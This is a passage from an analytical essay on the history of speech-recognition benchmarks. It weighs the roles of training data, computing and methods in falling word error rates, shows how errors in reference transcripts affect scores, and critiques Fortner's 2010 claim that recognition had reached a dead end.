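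Measured by the logarithm of the error rate, errors on conference meetings recorded with distant microphones fell 40% as fast from 2004 to 2007 as errors on broadcast news did from 1995 to 1998. Measured in log-odds, they fell 61% as fast. The choice of scale therefore accounts for about a third of the gap, and some of the rest is probably because the broadcast recordings of 1997 and 1998 were easier.

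## Separating the effects of data, computing and methods

BBN's 2004 broadcast-news system made 22% fewer errors than its 2003 system. More training data, faster computers and better methods could all have contributed. To narrow down the causes, Nguyen and colleagues added the changes one after another and measured the word error rate on the same development set each time.

| System | WER | Points gained |
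|---|---|---|
| 2003 system, about 200 hours of training speech | 13.4% | – |
| 843 hours | 12.1% | 1.3 |
| 1,700 hours, selected more strictly | 11.3% | 0.8 |
| Discriminative training for every acoustic model | 11.0% | 0.3 |
| A score for how long each word lasts | 10.9% | 0.1 |
| A new way of grouping speakers | 10.8% | 0.1 |
| Cutting the recording into longer pieces | 10.5% | 0.3 |
| New lexicon and language models | 10.4% | 0.1 |

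The extra hours account for 2.1 of the 3.0 points, and no other change gained more than 0.3. But BBN was already using discriminative training for some of its acoustic models in 2003, so the table understates what that method contributed over the years.

### Gains from better methods

IBM's 2004 telephone system had the lowest error rate in NIST's telephone tests that year. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports separate measurements for several of the system's parts.

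One part was context-dependent sound units. The "t" in "tea" differs from the "t" in "tree" because the mouth is already preparing for the next sound, so a recogniser does better with separate models for different neighbours. IBM used 45 basic sounds. With one neighbour on each side there are 45³, or about 91,000, combinations, and with three on each side about 370 billion, most of which never occur in any training set. A decision tree therefore uses features of the neighbouring sounds to group combinations that sound alike. IBM's tree had about 22,000 groups. Going from two neighbours on each side to three lowered the WER by 1.6 percentage points.

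In speaker adaptation, the recogniser uses a rough transcript of a person's speech to estimate how their voice differs from the average, then shifts its Gaussian mixture models to match. In IBM's system, one such shift reduced the WER by about one percentage point, or 5% in relative terms. The system already corrected for the speaker in other ways, so adaptation as a whole probably reduced the WER by more.

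Discriminative training changes what the acoustic model learns from. Ordinary training adjusts the model to make the recorded sounds as probable as possible given the correct words, and ignores the possibility that some wrong words fit the sounds equally well. Discriminative training takes the competing sentences into account. The version called minimum phone error (MPE) maximises

F = Σ P(s | sound) × A(s)

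where the sum runs over the candidate sentences s, P is the probability that the recogniser gives each one, and A is the number of speech sounds in the correct transcript minus the number of errors in s. Suppose that one candidate scores 10 and has a probability of 60%, while a rival scores 8 and has 40%. F is then 9.2. Shifting the probabilities to 70% and 30% raises it to 9.4, so the training moves the model in that direction.

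IBM's own invention, fMPE, used the same target to improve the numbers that describe each slice of sound:

y = x + M × h

Here x is the usual list of about 40 numbers, and h is a list of 700,000 that records which of 100,000 Gaussians best fit the slice and its neighbours. The matrix M, which the training learns, turns h into a small correction to x. On calls from the 2003 test, the error rates were:

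| Training | WER |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.1% |
| MPE | 20.6% |
| fMPE | 20.2% |
| fMPE and MPE | 19.2% |

The gain credited to each method depends on the order in which the methods are added. MPE gains 1.5 points when added first but only 1.0 after fMPE, while fMPE gains 1.9 points when added first and 1.4 after MPE. Order also matters in BBN's table, where each figure is the gain from adding a change to a system that already had all the changes above it.

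Chen and colleagues call fMPE the most important development "without a doubt" because it also reduced errors by 5% to 10% on other tasks, such as Mandarin news and speeches in the European Parliament. In their own figures, however, the wider sound context gave a slightly larger improvement.

Larger language models brought smaller gains. IBM first recognised the calls with a model containing about 4 million word sequences. Rescoring the candidates with a model containing 100 million and choosing the most probable word at each position, instead of the most probable sentence, together lowered the WER from 17.4% to 16.1%. BBN's new language model, built from about the same amount of text as the old one, kept about 730 million four-word sequences and took up 12 gigabytes. Together with the new lexicon, it lowered the WER by only a tenth of a point.

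An earlier IBM review, *Evolution of the performance of automatic speech recognition algorithms* (Padmanabhan, Saon and colleagues, 2001), reports a series of method changes tested with a fixed 70 hours of training data. The initial WER on voicemail messages was 34.7%. Treating common phrases such as "give me a call" as single dictionary entries lowered it to 32.3%. A mathematical transformation that separates similar sounds lowered it to 30.2%, choosing words position by position to 28.9%, and a vote among three systems to 28.5%.

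That is a relative reduction of 18%. Padmanabhan and colleagues also report that the WER on this task had more than halved in three years. On a logarithmic scale, the four measured steps account for less than a third of that fall, so most of it must have come from earlier work or more data.

### More hours of speech

Under EARS, the amount of training speech grew roughly tenfold. To collect telephone speech, the Linguistic Data Consortium paid volunteers a modest sum to call a number and discuss an assigned topic with a stranger. These calls, known as the Fisher collection, made up most of the 2,100 hours that IBM used in 2004.

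American news programmes come with captions for deaf viewers, so broadcast news systems could be trained without special recordings. Captions are often inaccurate, so BBN ran its recogniser on the sound and kept only phrases of at least three words on which the captions and the recogniser agreed. Cambridge instead gave its recogniser a language model built mainly from the captions and trained on all the output. Chan and Woodland (2004) found that using captioned recordings in this way lowered Cambridge's WER by around one percentage point.

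Measurements of WER against hours of training speech are scarce, and the best early ones come from Lori Lamel, Jean-Luc Gauvain and Gilles Adda at LIMSI. In 2000 they trained on a recogniser's transcripts of broadcast news, with and without filtering out the parts that disagreed with captions or other transcripts. *Unsupervised acoustic model training* (Lamel, Gauvain and Adda, 2002) reports further experiments with untranscribed recordings. *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Moore, 2003) reprints the results of both studies, including a 2002 series with fully supervised training.

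| 2000, unfiltered: hours | WER | 2000, filtered: hours | WER | 2002, supervised: hours | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.4% | 6 | 25.7% | 0.2 | 53.1% |
| 17 | 25.2% | 13 | 23.7% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 28 | 24.3% | 21 | 22.5% | 33 | 20.7% |
| 76 | 22.4% | 57 | 21.1% | 67 | 19.1% |
| 140 | 21.0% | 108 | 19.9% | 123 | 18.0% |

In the unfiltered series, each doubling of the hours of data lowered the WER by about 1.3 points, whether from 8 hours to 16 or from 70 to 140. The WER therefore fell steadily as the data grew exponentially. Filtering removed 32 of the 140 hours and still lowered the WER by 1.1 points, so transcript quality mattered too.

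Training data includes text for the language model as well as recorded speech. LIMSI normally trained its language model on more than a billion words. When the researchers cut this to 1.8 million, a recogniser trained on 135 hours of automatically transcribed speech had a WER of 37.4%. A recogniser trained on only 4 hours of speech, but with the full text, had almost the same WER, 37.3%.

The training data also has to resemble the test. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained one acoustic model on 70 hours of voicemail and another on 250 hours of Switchboard calls. On voicemail, the voicemail model had a WER of 36.3% and the Switchboard model 46.8%, even though both used a language model suited to voicemail. The Switchboard model did better on Switchboard, with 38.5% against 57.3%. The same is true of text for training language models. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on 3.6 million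 words of Switchboard transcripts predicted the words of the 2003 test calls better than one trained on 525 million words from the web, with a perplexity of 77 against 90. A model trained on 23 million words of Fisher transcripts did better still, at 58.

### Extrapolating to zero errors

Roger Moore of the British company 20/20 Speech tried to estimate how much training data a recogniser would need to match a human listener. He plotted LIMSI's error rates against the logarithm of the training hours, drew straight lines through them and extended the lines to zero error. The lines reached zero at 3 million to 10 million hours for the 2000 results and at 600,000 to 800,000 hours for the 2002 results.

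Moore estimated that a person hears roughly 1,000 hours of speech by the age of two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty. On these figures, a recogniser would need between 4 and 70 lifetimes of listening to make no errors, and would still have a WER of 10% to 20% after a ten-year-old's 10,000 hours. He concluded that more data alone would not be enough and that researchers needed methods that learned more from each hour, so that errors would fall faster as data was added.

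The weak point is the straight line. Any line that slopes downward on this kind of plot must cross zero, whatever the data describe, and a little further on it gives a negative number of errors. A power law is just as simple and has no such problem:

E = c × H^(−α)

Here E is the error rate, H is the number of hours, and c and α are constants. Each doubling of the data removes the same share of the remaining errors, so the error rate gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. Least-squares fits to the unfiltered results of 2000 give α = 0.08, or a relative reduction of 5.4% per doubling, and these predictions:

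| Hours of training speech | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 21.1% | 21.2% |
| 10,000 | 13.1% | 15.1% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 100 million | −4.3% | 7.2% |

Over the range LIMSI measured, the two curves are practically the same, and both come within a quarter of a point of every result. The line fits the unfiltered series slightly better, and the power law the filtered series. Five results between 8 and 140 hours are not enough to show what happens at 10 million hours, 70,000 times the largest amount tested.

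The supervised series of 2002 covers a wider range and does not follow a straight line. Doubling the training data cut the error rate by about 8.5 points between 0.2 hours and 1 hour, but by only 1.4 points between 33 and 123 hours. A line fitted to all five results reaches zero error at about 2,700 hours. The estimate falls in Moore's range only if the two smallest training sets are left out, which moves it to about 750,000 hours. Because the estimate depends so heavily on those two points, it is very weak evidence of how much data perfect recognition would need.

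BBN soon provided a better test by training on up to 3,573 hours:

| Hours | WER |
|---|---|
| 297 | 12.0% |
| 602 | 11.4% |
| 843 | 11.0% |
| 2,130 | 10.6% |
| 3,573 | 10.5% |

If LIMSI's straight line had kept its slope, the twelvefold increase would have brought BBN's 12.0% down to about 7.3%. The power law predicts 9.8%, which is much closer to the actual 10.5% but still too low. BBN's recogniser and test recordings differed from LIMSI's, so this is only a rough check.

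Nguyen and colleagues thought that their acoustic models had saturated after about 2,000 hours and might need a radically different design. But the last hours added may also have been less useful. When BBN selected recordings more strictly, requiring a pause before and after each phrase, error on a different development set was 0.8 points lower with 1,700 hours than with 843. *Progress in the CU-HTK Broadcast News Transcription System* (Gales, Kim and colleagues, 2006) describes a similar complication at Cambridge, where the team checked how close each source was to the development recordings before deciding the order in which to add them. If the most suitable data are added first, the curve will flatten even when the recogniser could still learn from more data of that kind.

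Moore was probably right that adding data alone was an inefficient way to progress, but a method can be valuable without changing the slope. With α at 0.08, a method that removes 10% of the errors at every data size reduces errors as much as training on nearly four times as many hours of speech.

### What faster computers contributed

Computing is the hardest of the three causes to measure. Baker, Deng and colleagues (2009), in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, give it much of the credit for progress since 1975, because it let researchers run complex experiments in less than a day. They say that the amount of computing available for a given cost doubled every 12 to 18 months. Over ten years, that could mean anything from a hundredfold to a thousandfold increase.

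The effect of computing is easiest to see in recognition itself. In 2004, IBM built two systems from the same training data. On that year's test calls, the system that had to keep up with the recording had a WER of 19.0%, while the one that could take ten times as long had a WER of 15.2%. The slower system also ran more stages, so the 20% relative reduction shows what IBM could do with the extra time, not what the same program would gain from a faster processor.

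Training needed far more computing. One pass of discriminative training over 2,000 hours of speech, for a particularly detailed acoustic model, took IBM slightly more than 80 days of processor time. On a machine a hundred times slower, the cautious estimate for 1994, the same pass would have taken about 22 years. Researchers could have split the work among many processors, but few laboratories could have afforded to do this for an experiment that might fail.

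Better programming can take the place of hardware. IBM cut the running time of the same detailed model from ten times the length of the recording to 3.3 times, with no loss of accuracy. Directly representing the three neighbouring sounds on each side of a given sound would have needed hundreds of billions of connections, but IBM's engineers built the representation with about 5 million, on a machine with 6 gigabytes of memory.

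*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) usually estimates progress in software by subtracting the part due to hardware from overall progress. This is workable for chess programs because anyone can run the same program on slow and fast machines and compare its strength. Grace attributes about half of the improvement in chess to hardware, with a lot of uncertainty.

The subtraction is much less meaningful for speech recognition, because each cause made the others possible. Chen and colleagues cite a 1986 paper for an older form of discriminative training, but laboratories needed much more computing power before they could apply it to thousands of hours of speech. More data also required bigger models, which take longer to train and run. BBN's acoustic model grew from 354,000 Gaussians at 297 hours to 1.46 million at 3,573 hours. Without the caption methods, most of that speech would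 have had no usable transcripts. It isn't clear whether the resulting gain came from the data, the method of selecting it or the machines that processed it.

Most progress reports don't separate the causes of improvement. In *Recent Improvements in Speech Recognition Performance on Large Vocabulary Conversational Speech*, Huang, Kingsbury and colleagues report a 20% relative gain on voicemail in one year from "several new algorithms and an increased amount of training data". Cambridge's gain of more than 25% over its 2003 broadcast system likewise came from a combination of extra recordings, improved training and the merging of several systems.

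### Old methods on new data

An experiment could divide the credit better than the historical record does. It would train an old recogniser and a new one, each on the old data and on the new data, and test all four versions on the same recordings. BBN came close to doing this, as its published results fill three of the four places:

| | About 200 hours | 1,700 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 methods | 13.4% | 11.3% |
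| 2004 methods | Not reported | 10.4% |

If the new methods removed the same share of errors with either amount of data, the missing figure would be about 12.3%. But if they needed a lot of data to work well, it might be 13.0%. The new methods would then lower the error rate by 0.4 points on the old data and 0.9 on the new, while the extra data would lower it by 2.1 points for the old recogniser and 2.6 for the new one. Part of the improvement would come from combining the two, and there would be no correct way to split that part between them. Averaging the results of adding the data first and adding the methods first is a conventional way to get a single answer.

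Chen and colleagues estimate that data and methods contributed about equally to IBM's progress. Increasing the telephone training data from 360 to 2,100 hours reduced the WER on the 2003 test from 30.2% to 25.9%, a relative reduction of 14%, and about half of this came through the language model. The finished system scored 16.1% on the same test, compared with 20.4% for the best system of 2003, a relative reduction of 21%. If the 14% also held for the finished system, only about 8% would remain for methods, and data would have contributed more. Both splits are uncertain, because IBM measured the effect of data on a much weaker recogniser and the 20.4% came from whichever system had won in 2003.

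Whoever runs the full experiment has to decide what counts as the old method. An old recogniser limited to its original number of Gaussians could hardly benefit from ten times the data, but allowing it more Gaussians gives it computing power that its designers never had. Its settings would also need retuning for the larger training set. To include computing as a third cause, the experimenters would have to run each of the four tests under both an old and a new limit on processor time, making eight tests in all. Dragon entered its 1998 system in the telephone test of 2000, which shows that laboratories could keep an old recogniser working. The next step would have been to retrain that system on newer data.

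### Whether yearly tests favoured refinements

Nearly all the gains in these papers came from improving a single design, the hidden Markov model with Gaussian mixtures. Some researchers blamed the tests for this reliance on one design. In his 1995 lecture *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, Bourlard argued that the habit of pursuing whatever lowers the word error rate often suppresses innovation. He developed the argument in a 1996 paper of the same title with Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan.

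Laboratories had tuned the leading design for years, so almost any sufficiently new approach would do worse at first. A laboratory that has to report a score every year therefore tends to drop a new approach before tuning it as much as the old one. Bourlard mentions one idea that first raised the error rate to 130% but eventually improved recognition.

Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, compare reducing error rates to walking through a landscape in which height represents the error rate. Someone who only walks downhill ends up at the bottom of the nearest valley, although there may be a much deeper one beyond the next ridge. They add that researchers rarely publish reports of changes that made a system worse, and suspect that researchers hold these back more often than journals reject them. Other laboratories then cannot learn where a method stops working.

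The EARS systems fit this description quite well. Even fMPE, the most original of IBM's methods, began as a correction of zero to the existing system, so error rates did not have to rise before they could fall. But we would see the same pattern if the established design had been the best one available. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a record of promising ideas that laboratories abandoned because of a bad score, and Hermansky and Morgan complain that the literature lacks one.

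Baker and colleagues call common recordings and rigorous benchmark tests critical to the development of more powerful recognisers. Morgan co-wrote that paper, so his earlier criticism was probably of how researchers used the tests, not of testing itself. Without yearly scores, there may also have been no programme, if Church and Hestness are right that DARPA would not have funded research on any other terms.

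A new approach could also survive a bad start. Laboratories could test it privately between the official rounds and keep submitting their established system, or they could combine the two. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, by Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, describes a neural-network recogniser for broadcast news that uses an unusual description of the sound alongside conventional models. A new system that is worse overall can still improve such a combination if it makes different mistakes. But combining systems doesn't help an approach that has to replace the whole recogniser, which was the kind that most worried Bourlard and his colleagues.

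## Deciding what the flattening or end of a curve means

A best-result curve that levels off or stops has three common explanations. The benchmark may be saturated, meaning that its remaining errors no longer separate good systems from better ones. The current methods may have stopped improving. Or the testers and their sponsors may have moved on.

The remaining errors and later results help distinguish these explanations. On a saturated benchmark, the best recognisers make about as many errors as careful transcribers do, and many of the remaining errors are faults in the reference transcript. If the methods have stalled, the errors are real, and laboratories keep working on the same task without reducing them. If testing has moved elsewhere, the curve ends, and later recognisers usually do better on the old recordings. A benchmark can go through more than one of these stages, as the telephone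 tests did.

### How many errors people make

To recognise saturation, researchers need to know how well people do on the same recordings. *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues, 1996) reports that many people believed machines had nearly caught up with humans on restricted tasks, but that few extensive comparisons existed for large vocabularies. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) collected the lowest published error rates for people and machines on six sets of recordings.

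| Material | People | Best recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits, share of strings with an error | 0.009% | 0.72% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% |
| Resource Management, word-pair grammar | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Business news read aloud, headset | About 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Business news read aloud, low-cost microphone | 0.8% | About 24% |
| Switchboard calls | 4% | 43% |
| Twenty keywords in Switchboard calls, share missed | 7.4% | 31.1% |

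On most of these tasks, recognisers made at least ten times as many errors as people. For letters, the gap is wider than the table shows, because people heard the letters run together while the machine was given them one at a time. For keywords, people only judged segments that a machine had already picked out, so their miss rate couldn't have been below 7.2%.

Some of the human figures, though, rest on little data or overstate how accurate a single listener is. The Resource Management figure comes from one listener, who got 3 of 2,561 words wrong. The business news figures come from a majority vote among three listeners, after the experimenters had corrected misspelt names such as "Fanny May". The vote had an error rate of 0.5%, averaged over all the microphones, compared with 1.9% for individual listeners. In another study of newspaper sentences, individual native speakers had an error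 rate of 2.6%, and one American recogniser had 5.2% on the sentences read by Americans, only twice the human rate.

The 4% error rate for Switchboard became the standard figure for human transcription of conversation. According to Lippmann, linguists and speech scientists checked more than 14,000 transcribed words by listening repeatedly, examining the waveform and voting on difficult passages. They found that the original transcribers, court reporters and temporary staff, had made errors on 4% of the words. But Lippmann's only source is a personal communication, so later researchers had no data to check.

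*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports another measurement of the human error rate. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, and one week it included NIST's March 2000 telephone test without comment. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. Their error rate was 5.9% on the Switchboard calls between strangers and 11.3% on the CallHome calls between friends and relatives.

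IBM thought 5.9% looked high and commissioned its own measurement from the transcription company Appen. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) describe the procedure in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Three experienced transcribers studied the Linguistic Data Consortium's guidelines, then each transcribed the same test, taking 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked all three versions.

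| Transcriber | Switchboard, before and after checking | CallHome, before and after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Appen 1 | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| Appen 2 | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Appen 3 | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's supplier, after correction | 5.9% | 11.3% |

IBM reported its best transcriber's error rates, 5.1% and 6.8%, as human performance. Using the best transcriber explains little of the difference from Microsoft's figures, because the averages for the three checked transcripts were only slightly higher, at 5.3% and 7.4%.

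The kind of work mattered more, especially for CallHome. Microsoft's transcribers heard short segments from one side of a call. IBM's could listen to the whole conversation, which would help with unfamiliar words and ways of speaking, Stolcke and Droppo report in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017). On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. Saon and colleagues attribute most of the CallHome difference to such omissions. Someone doing ordinary commercial work may also drop a stuttered "I" on purpose to make the text read better.

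Efforts to improve the human score have no natural stopping point. Stolcke and Droppo point out that more transcribers could take part, or could discuss their disagreements. On NIST's 2003 telephone test, the Linguistic Data Consortium found that very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of the words, and quick ones on 9.6%. The careful rate is the better guide to saturation because it is closer to the point where the recording itself is ambiguous, although the quick rate is closer to what a customer would get. For other kinds of English speech, including broadcasts and meetings, *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) puts human error at roughly 1.3% to 6.3%.

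### Errors in the reference transcripts

When Microsoft's figures came out, a commenter on Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) asked who had made the perfect transcript if professionals got 5.9% of the words wrong. People made the reference transcripts too, so those also contain errors, and a recogniser is marked wrong whenever it correctly transcribes a word that is wrong in the reference.

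Suppose that every error is a substitution, that a share w of the recogniser's words and a share e of the reference's words are wrong, and that the two sets of errors are independent and never coincide on the same wrong word. A word then counts as correct only if both are right, so

measured error = 1 − (1 − w)(1 − e) = w + e − w × e

A perfect recogniser (w = 0) still has a measured error of e. When e is 2%, halving the true error from 40% to 20% almost halves the measured error, from 41.2% to 21.6%. Halving the true error from 4% to 2% lowers the measured error by only a third, from 5.9% to 4.0%. Progress therefore appears to slow as the true error approaches the error in the reference, even if the recogniser improves as fast as before. A recogniser trained on similar transcripts can score below e, because it can learn the transcribers' habits and make some of the same mistakes.

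*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test. They hired a linguist to check the reference transcripts against the recordings. The linguist could consult transcripts from four paid human services but no machine output.

Most of the changes concerned contractions. The program that prepared the reference had expanded every one, so "I'm" always became "I am". A recogniser that misheard "I'm" as "him" would then have two errors counted against it, a substitution and a deletion, instead of one. The linguist restored the form each speaker had used and also corrected wrong words. Faria and colleagues do not report how much each kind of correction lowered the error rate.

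| System | WER, uncorrected reference | WER, corrected reference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM research system | 4.39% | 2.72% | 38% |
| Microsoft Azure | 7.95% | 6.08% | 24% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 8.05% | 5.65% | 30% |
| Baseline built with the Kaldi toolkit | 9.92% | 8.15% | 18% |
| Google Cloud | 10.86% | 8.65% | 20% |
| IBM Watson, older model | 12.20% | 10.42% | 15% |

Every system improved by between 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points, although the worst made nearly three times as many errors as the best. So the faults in the reference added roughly the same amount to each score, as the formula predicts for low error rates. They made up more than a third of the best system's measured errors but only about a seventh of the worst system's.

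Faria and colleagues then also changed the scoring rules, for instance by no longer penalising recognisers for leaving out "uh-huh". All the changes together lowered the IBM system's WER from 4.63% to 2.30%. They also changed the order of two commercial systems three times. Amazon's system was ahead under the original rules, with a WER of 8.25% against 8.62% for Microsoft's, but fell slightly behind once the scoring used a later DARPA test's list of equivalent word forms. Correcting the reference put Amazon's ahead again. Microsoft's regained the lead when missing "uh-huh"s stopped counting as errors, and finished with 4.50% against 5.01% for Amazon's. If the ranking depends on decisions like these, the benchmark has become a poor way to choose between good systems.

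Two of the paid human services scored 4.84% and 4.33% against the corrected reference, partly because people skip words that add little meaning.

Another sign of saturation is that the same speech is hard for machines and people. Stolcke and Droppo compared Microsoft's recogniser with its transcribers and found a correlation of 0.65 between their error rates for individual Switchboard speakers. Both mostly confused, dropped or added short words such as "I", "it" and "and". At a 2017 conference, visitors were shown a human and a machine transcript of the same sentence, alongside the reference, and tried to pick the human one. They succeeded in 188 of 353 trials (53%), which is not significantly better than guessing.

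A long-used test can also make the task look closer to solved than it is. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers in the 2000 test also appear in the training recordings. Microsoft's recogniser made more errors on the four new speakers, 7.5% against 5.9% for the other 36. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same difference, 7.7% against 6.0%. The new speakers were probably simply harder to understand, although four people are too few to be sure. Repeated tuning is a separate concern, and according to Faria and colleagues, the developers of the IBM research system acknowledged optimising its settings on the test set.

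None of this applied to conversational speech in the early 2000s. If faults in the 2004 reference transcripts added about two percentage points to the measured error rate, they would account for only about an eighth of that year's lowest error rate on telephone speech, 15.2%.

### Fortner's case for a dead end

The best-known argument that speech recognition had reached its limit is Robert Fortner's *Rest in Peas*, published in May 2010. Fortner reproduces NIST's chart and says that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001" at 80%, well below human accuracy of up to 98%. He writes that more data and faster computers no longer helped, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon found the situation unchanged in 2006. DARPA then withdrew its funding.

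His explanation is that recognisers choose the most likely words without using their meanings. He argues that the sound of speech doesn't carry enough information to identify the words, even when combined with statistics from large amounts of text. He adds that attempts to give computers grammar and word meanings had also fallen short. He concludes that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a "dead end".

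One of Fortner's premises is that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002, but NIST lists tests of English telephone conversations in spring 2003 and October 2004. The mistake matters because error rates fell sharply in those two years. Error rates from different years are easiest to compare on the same recordings. For their 2017 paper, Saon and colleagues ran new recognisers on the old official tests, which nobody had used for more than a decade.

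| Test recordings | Lowest official WER that year | IBM's 2004 system | An IBM system of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2002 | 23.9% | – | 10.7% |
| Spring 2003 | 20.4% | 16.1% | 10.2% |
| October 2004 | 15.2% | 15.2% | 10.1% |

IBM's 2004 system passed the supposed ceiling of 80% accuracy six years before Fortner wrote, with the same basic design as earlier systems. The 2017 results also rule out saturation, because at least a third of the errors in 2004, and more than half of those in 2002, were real mistakes that a later recogniser could avoid.

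The flat stretch was real, however. In March 2000, Dragon's two-year-old system did about as well as most of the new ones, and the lowest error rate fell only slightly in the next two years, though on different recordings. Several laboratories were working on telephone speech and most made little progress, which suggests that the methods stalled for about four years.

Fortner's claim that extra data made no difference is also mostly wrong. IBM clearly lowered its error rate by adding telephone recordings. His claim is more accurate for very large amounts of speech, because BBN's acoustic models improved little beyond 2,000 hours.

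He also switches between tasks. The essay follows the growing vocabularies of dictation products, then says that accuracy was "90% wrong in 1993", a figure that can only be for conversation. Jeff Foley of Nuance, which sold Dragon's dictation software, objected to this in a comment quoted by kmaclean (2010) in *Rest in Peas*, a forum post that borrowed the essay's title. Dictation software is designed for one person speaking deliberately into a good microphone, not for transcribing two people chatting. Accuracy also varied within telephone speech. In autumn 1997, according to ISIP, the lowest error rates were 35.1% on calls between strangers and 53.7% on calls between friends and relatives.

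Foley also disputed the claim that the core methods dated from the 1950s and 1960s and had not changed. He credited Dragon's success to hidden Markov models. These models did come from the 1960s, when government-sponsored researchers proposed them for cryptography, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. But laboratories later added many new methods, such as the training methods behind IBM's 2004 result.

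Lippmann's experiments count against Fortner's explanation more than any date does, because they show how well people recognise words without help from meaning. Three listeners heard sentences made by putting random one-syllable words into a fixed frame, so that grammar and sense gave almost no help. They got 2.0% of the inserted words wrong. The best recogniser of 1991, using a vocabulary of about the same size, had an error rate of 17% on Resource Management without a grammar. At least in clear speech, the sound carried far more information than recognisers were extracting.

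Conversation is a harder case, and it gives Fortner's argument some support. Listeners who heard fragments of casual speech got about 45% of the words wrong when the fragments lasted 0.3 seconds, 15% at one second and 5% at two seconds. They needed the surrounding speech, but two seconds of it is far too little to understand the conversation. In the keyword experiment, the machine's miss rate was 31.1%, while people's was 12.8% with almost no context and 7.4% with two seconds of context on either side. Better hearing therefore accounted for about three quarters of people's improvement over the machine.

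By 2010, Fortner had good reason to say that the established design was yielding smaller gains, but not that recognition without understanding had reached its limit. It would have been hard to tell one from the other when so few laboratories were trying anything else. In a comment on Language Log's post, Athanassios Protopapas recalls telling interviewers at BBN in 1996 that he wanted to work on neural networks for speech, and being "almost laughed out of the room". A year after Fortner's essay, deep neural networks cut error rates sharply, and they too learned from recordings without any account of what the words meant.

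### Funding and the order of events

NIST's telephone curves have no points after 2004, so an observer in 2010 could not tell from them whether recognition had improved. The end of a test series is better evidence about its sponsors than about recognisers, but Fortner treated the missing results as further evidence of failure.

In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, agreed that DARPA cut some speech funding in 2001 but said the cuts mainly affected dialogue systems, which hold spoken conversations with users. After the attacks of 11 September, the funding agencies shifted their attention, and DARPA started a large programme called GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation) to interpret huge volumes of speech and text in many languages, mostly for homeland security.

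NIST's list of tests fits this account fairly well, since the last telephone round already included Arabic and Mandarin. But Pieraccini gives no budgets, and he worked for a company that depended on confidence in speech recognition. Neither he nor Fortner mentions EARS, a program through which DARPA funded research on English telephone speech during the years when it had supposedly given up.

Fortner assumes that accuracy stopped improving and that funding then fell. The order may have been the reverse, since Speech Technology reports that DARPA's speech funding had already declined in the late 1990s. Less research would flatten the curve even if the methods could still improve a lot. Error rates fell quickly once DARPA was funding a large programme again, under EARS, which supports this reading. But EARS also brought much more training speech, so the recovery shows only that the methods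 could still improve with more money and data.

Pieraccini's other objection was that an accuracy figure means little outside a defined task. He says that companies could tune telephone services to accuracies above 90 percent, and that good design could handle the remaining mistakes. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* also pointed out that Fortner had left out voice search and dictation on mobile phones, where use was growing. These are good replies to the claim that speech recognition was dead, but they don't answer the narrower claim about conversation, because a technology can become popular for easy tasks while making no progress on hard ones.

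### What ended each curve

The table gives the most likely explanation for why each benchmark's curve flattened or ended. The human error rates come from different studies, so they are only a rough guide to how many real errors were left.

| Benchmark | Low WER near the end | Human error | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | 3.6% | 0.1% | Testing moved to newspaper text |
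| Air travel queries | 3.3% | No figure | Testing moved; most wrong answers no longer came from misheard words |
| Newspaper and business text | 6.6% | 0.4% | Testing moved to broadcasts |
| Broadcast news | 10.4% (BBN's development set, 2004) | About a sixth of the machine rate in 2002 | Testing moved to meetings and other languages |
| Telephone calls, flat stretch from 1998 to 2002 | 23.9% | 4.1% to 4.5% | Methods stalled for a time |
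| Telephone calls, end of tests in 2004 | 15.2% | 4.1% to 4.5% | Testing moved to meetings and other languages |
| Switchboard calls of 2000, still in use in 2022 | 4.6% (2.3% rescored) | 4.3% to 5.9% | Saturation |
| Meetings, head-worn microphones | 25.7% | Roughly 1% to 6% | Methods slowed, or the test was too small to show progress |

Only the Switchboard calls of 2000 became saturated, and that happened long after NIST stopped using them. Resource Management was not saturated, since the one listener who tried it made about a thirty-sixth as many errors as the recognizer. It is the benchmark most likely to be mistaken for a saturated one, because its 3.6% error rate is low and came near the end of the benchmark's use.

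The curve for meetings is the hardest to classify. Error rates were no lower in 2007 than in 2005, but the tests were small, and AMIDA's recogniser still improved somewhat by 2009. This suggests that progress was slow but had not stopped.

### How replacing tests distorts the record

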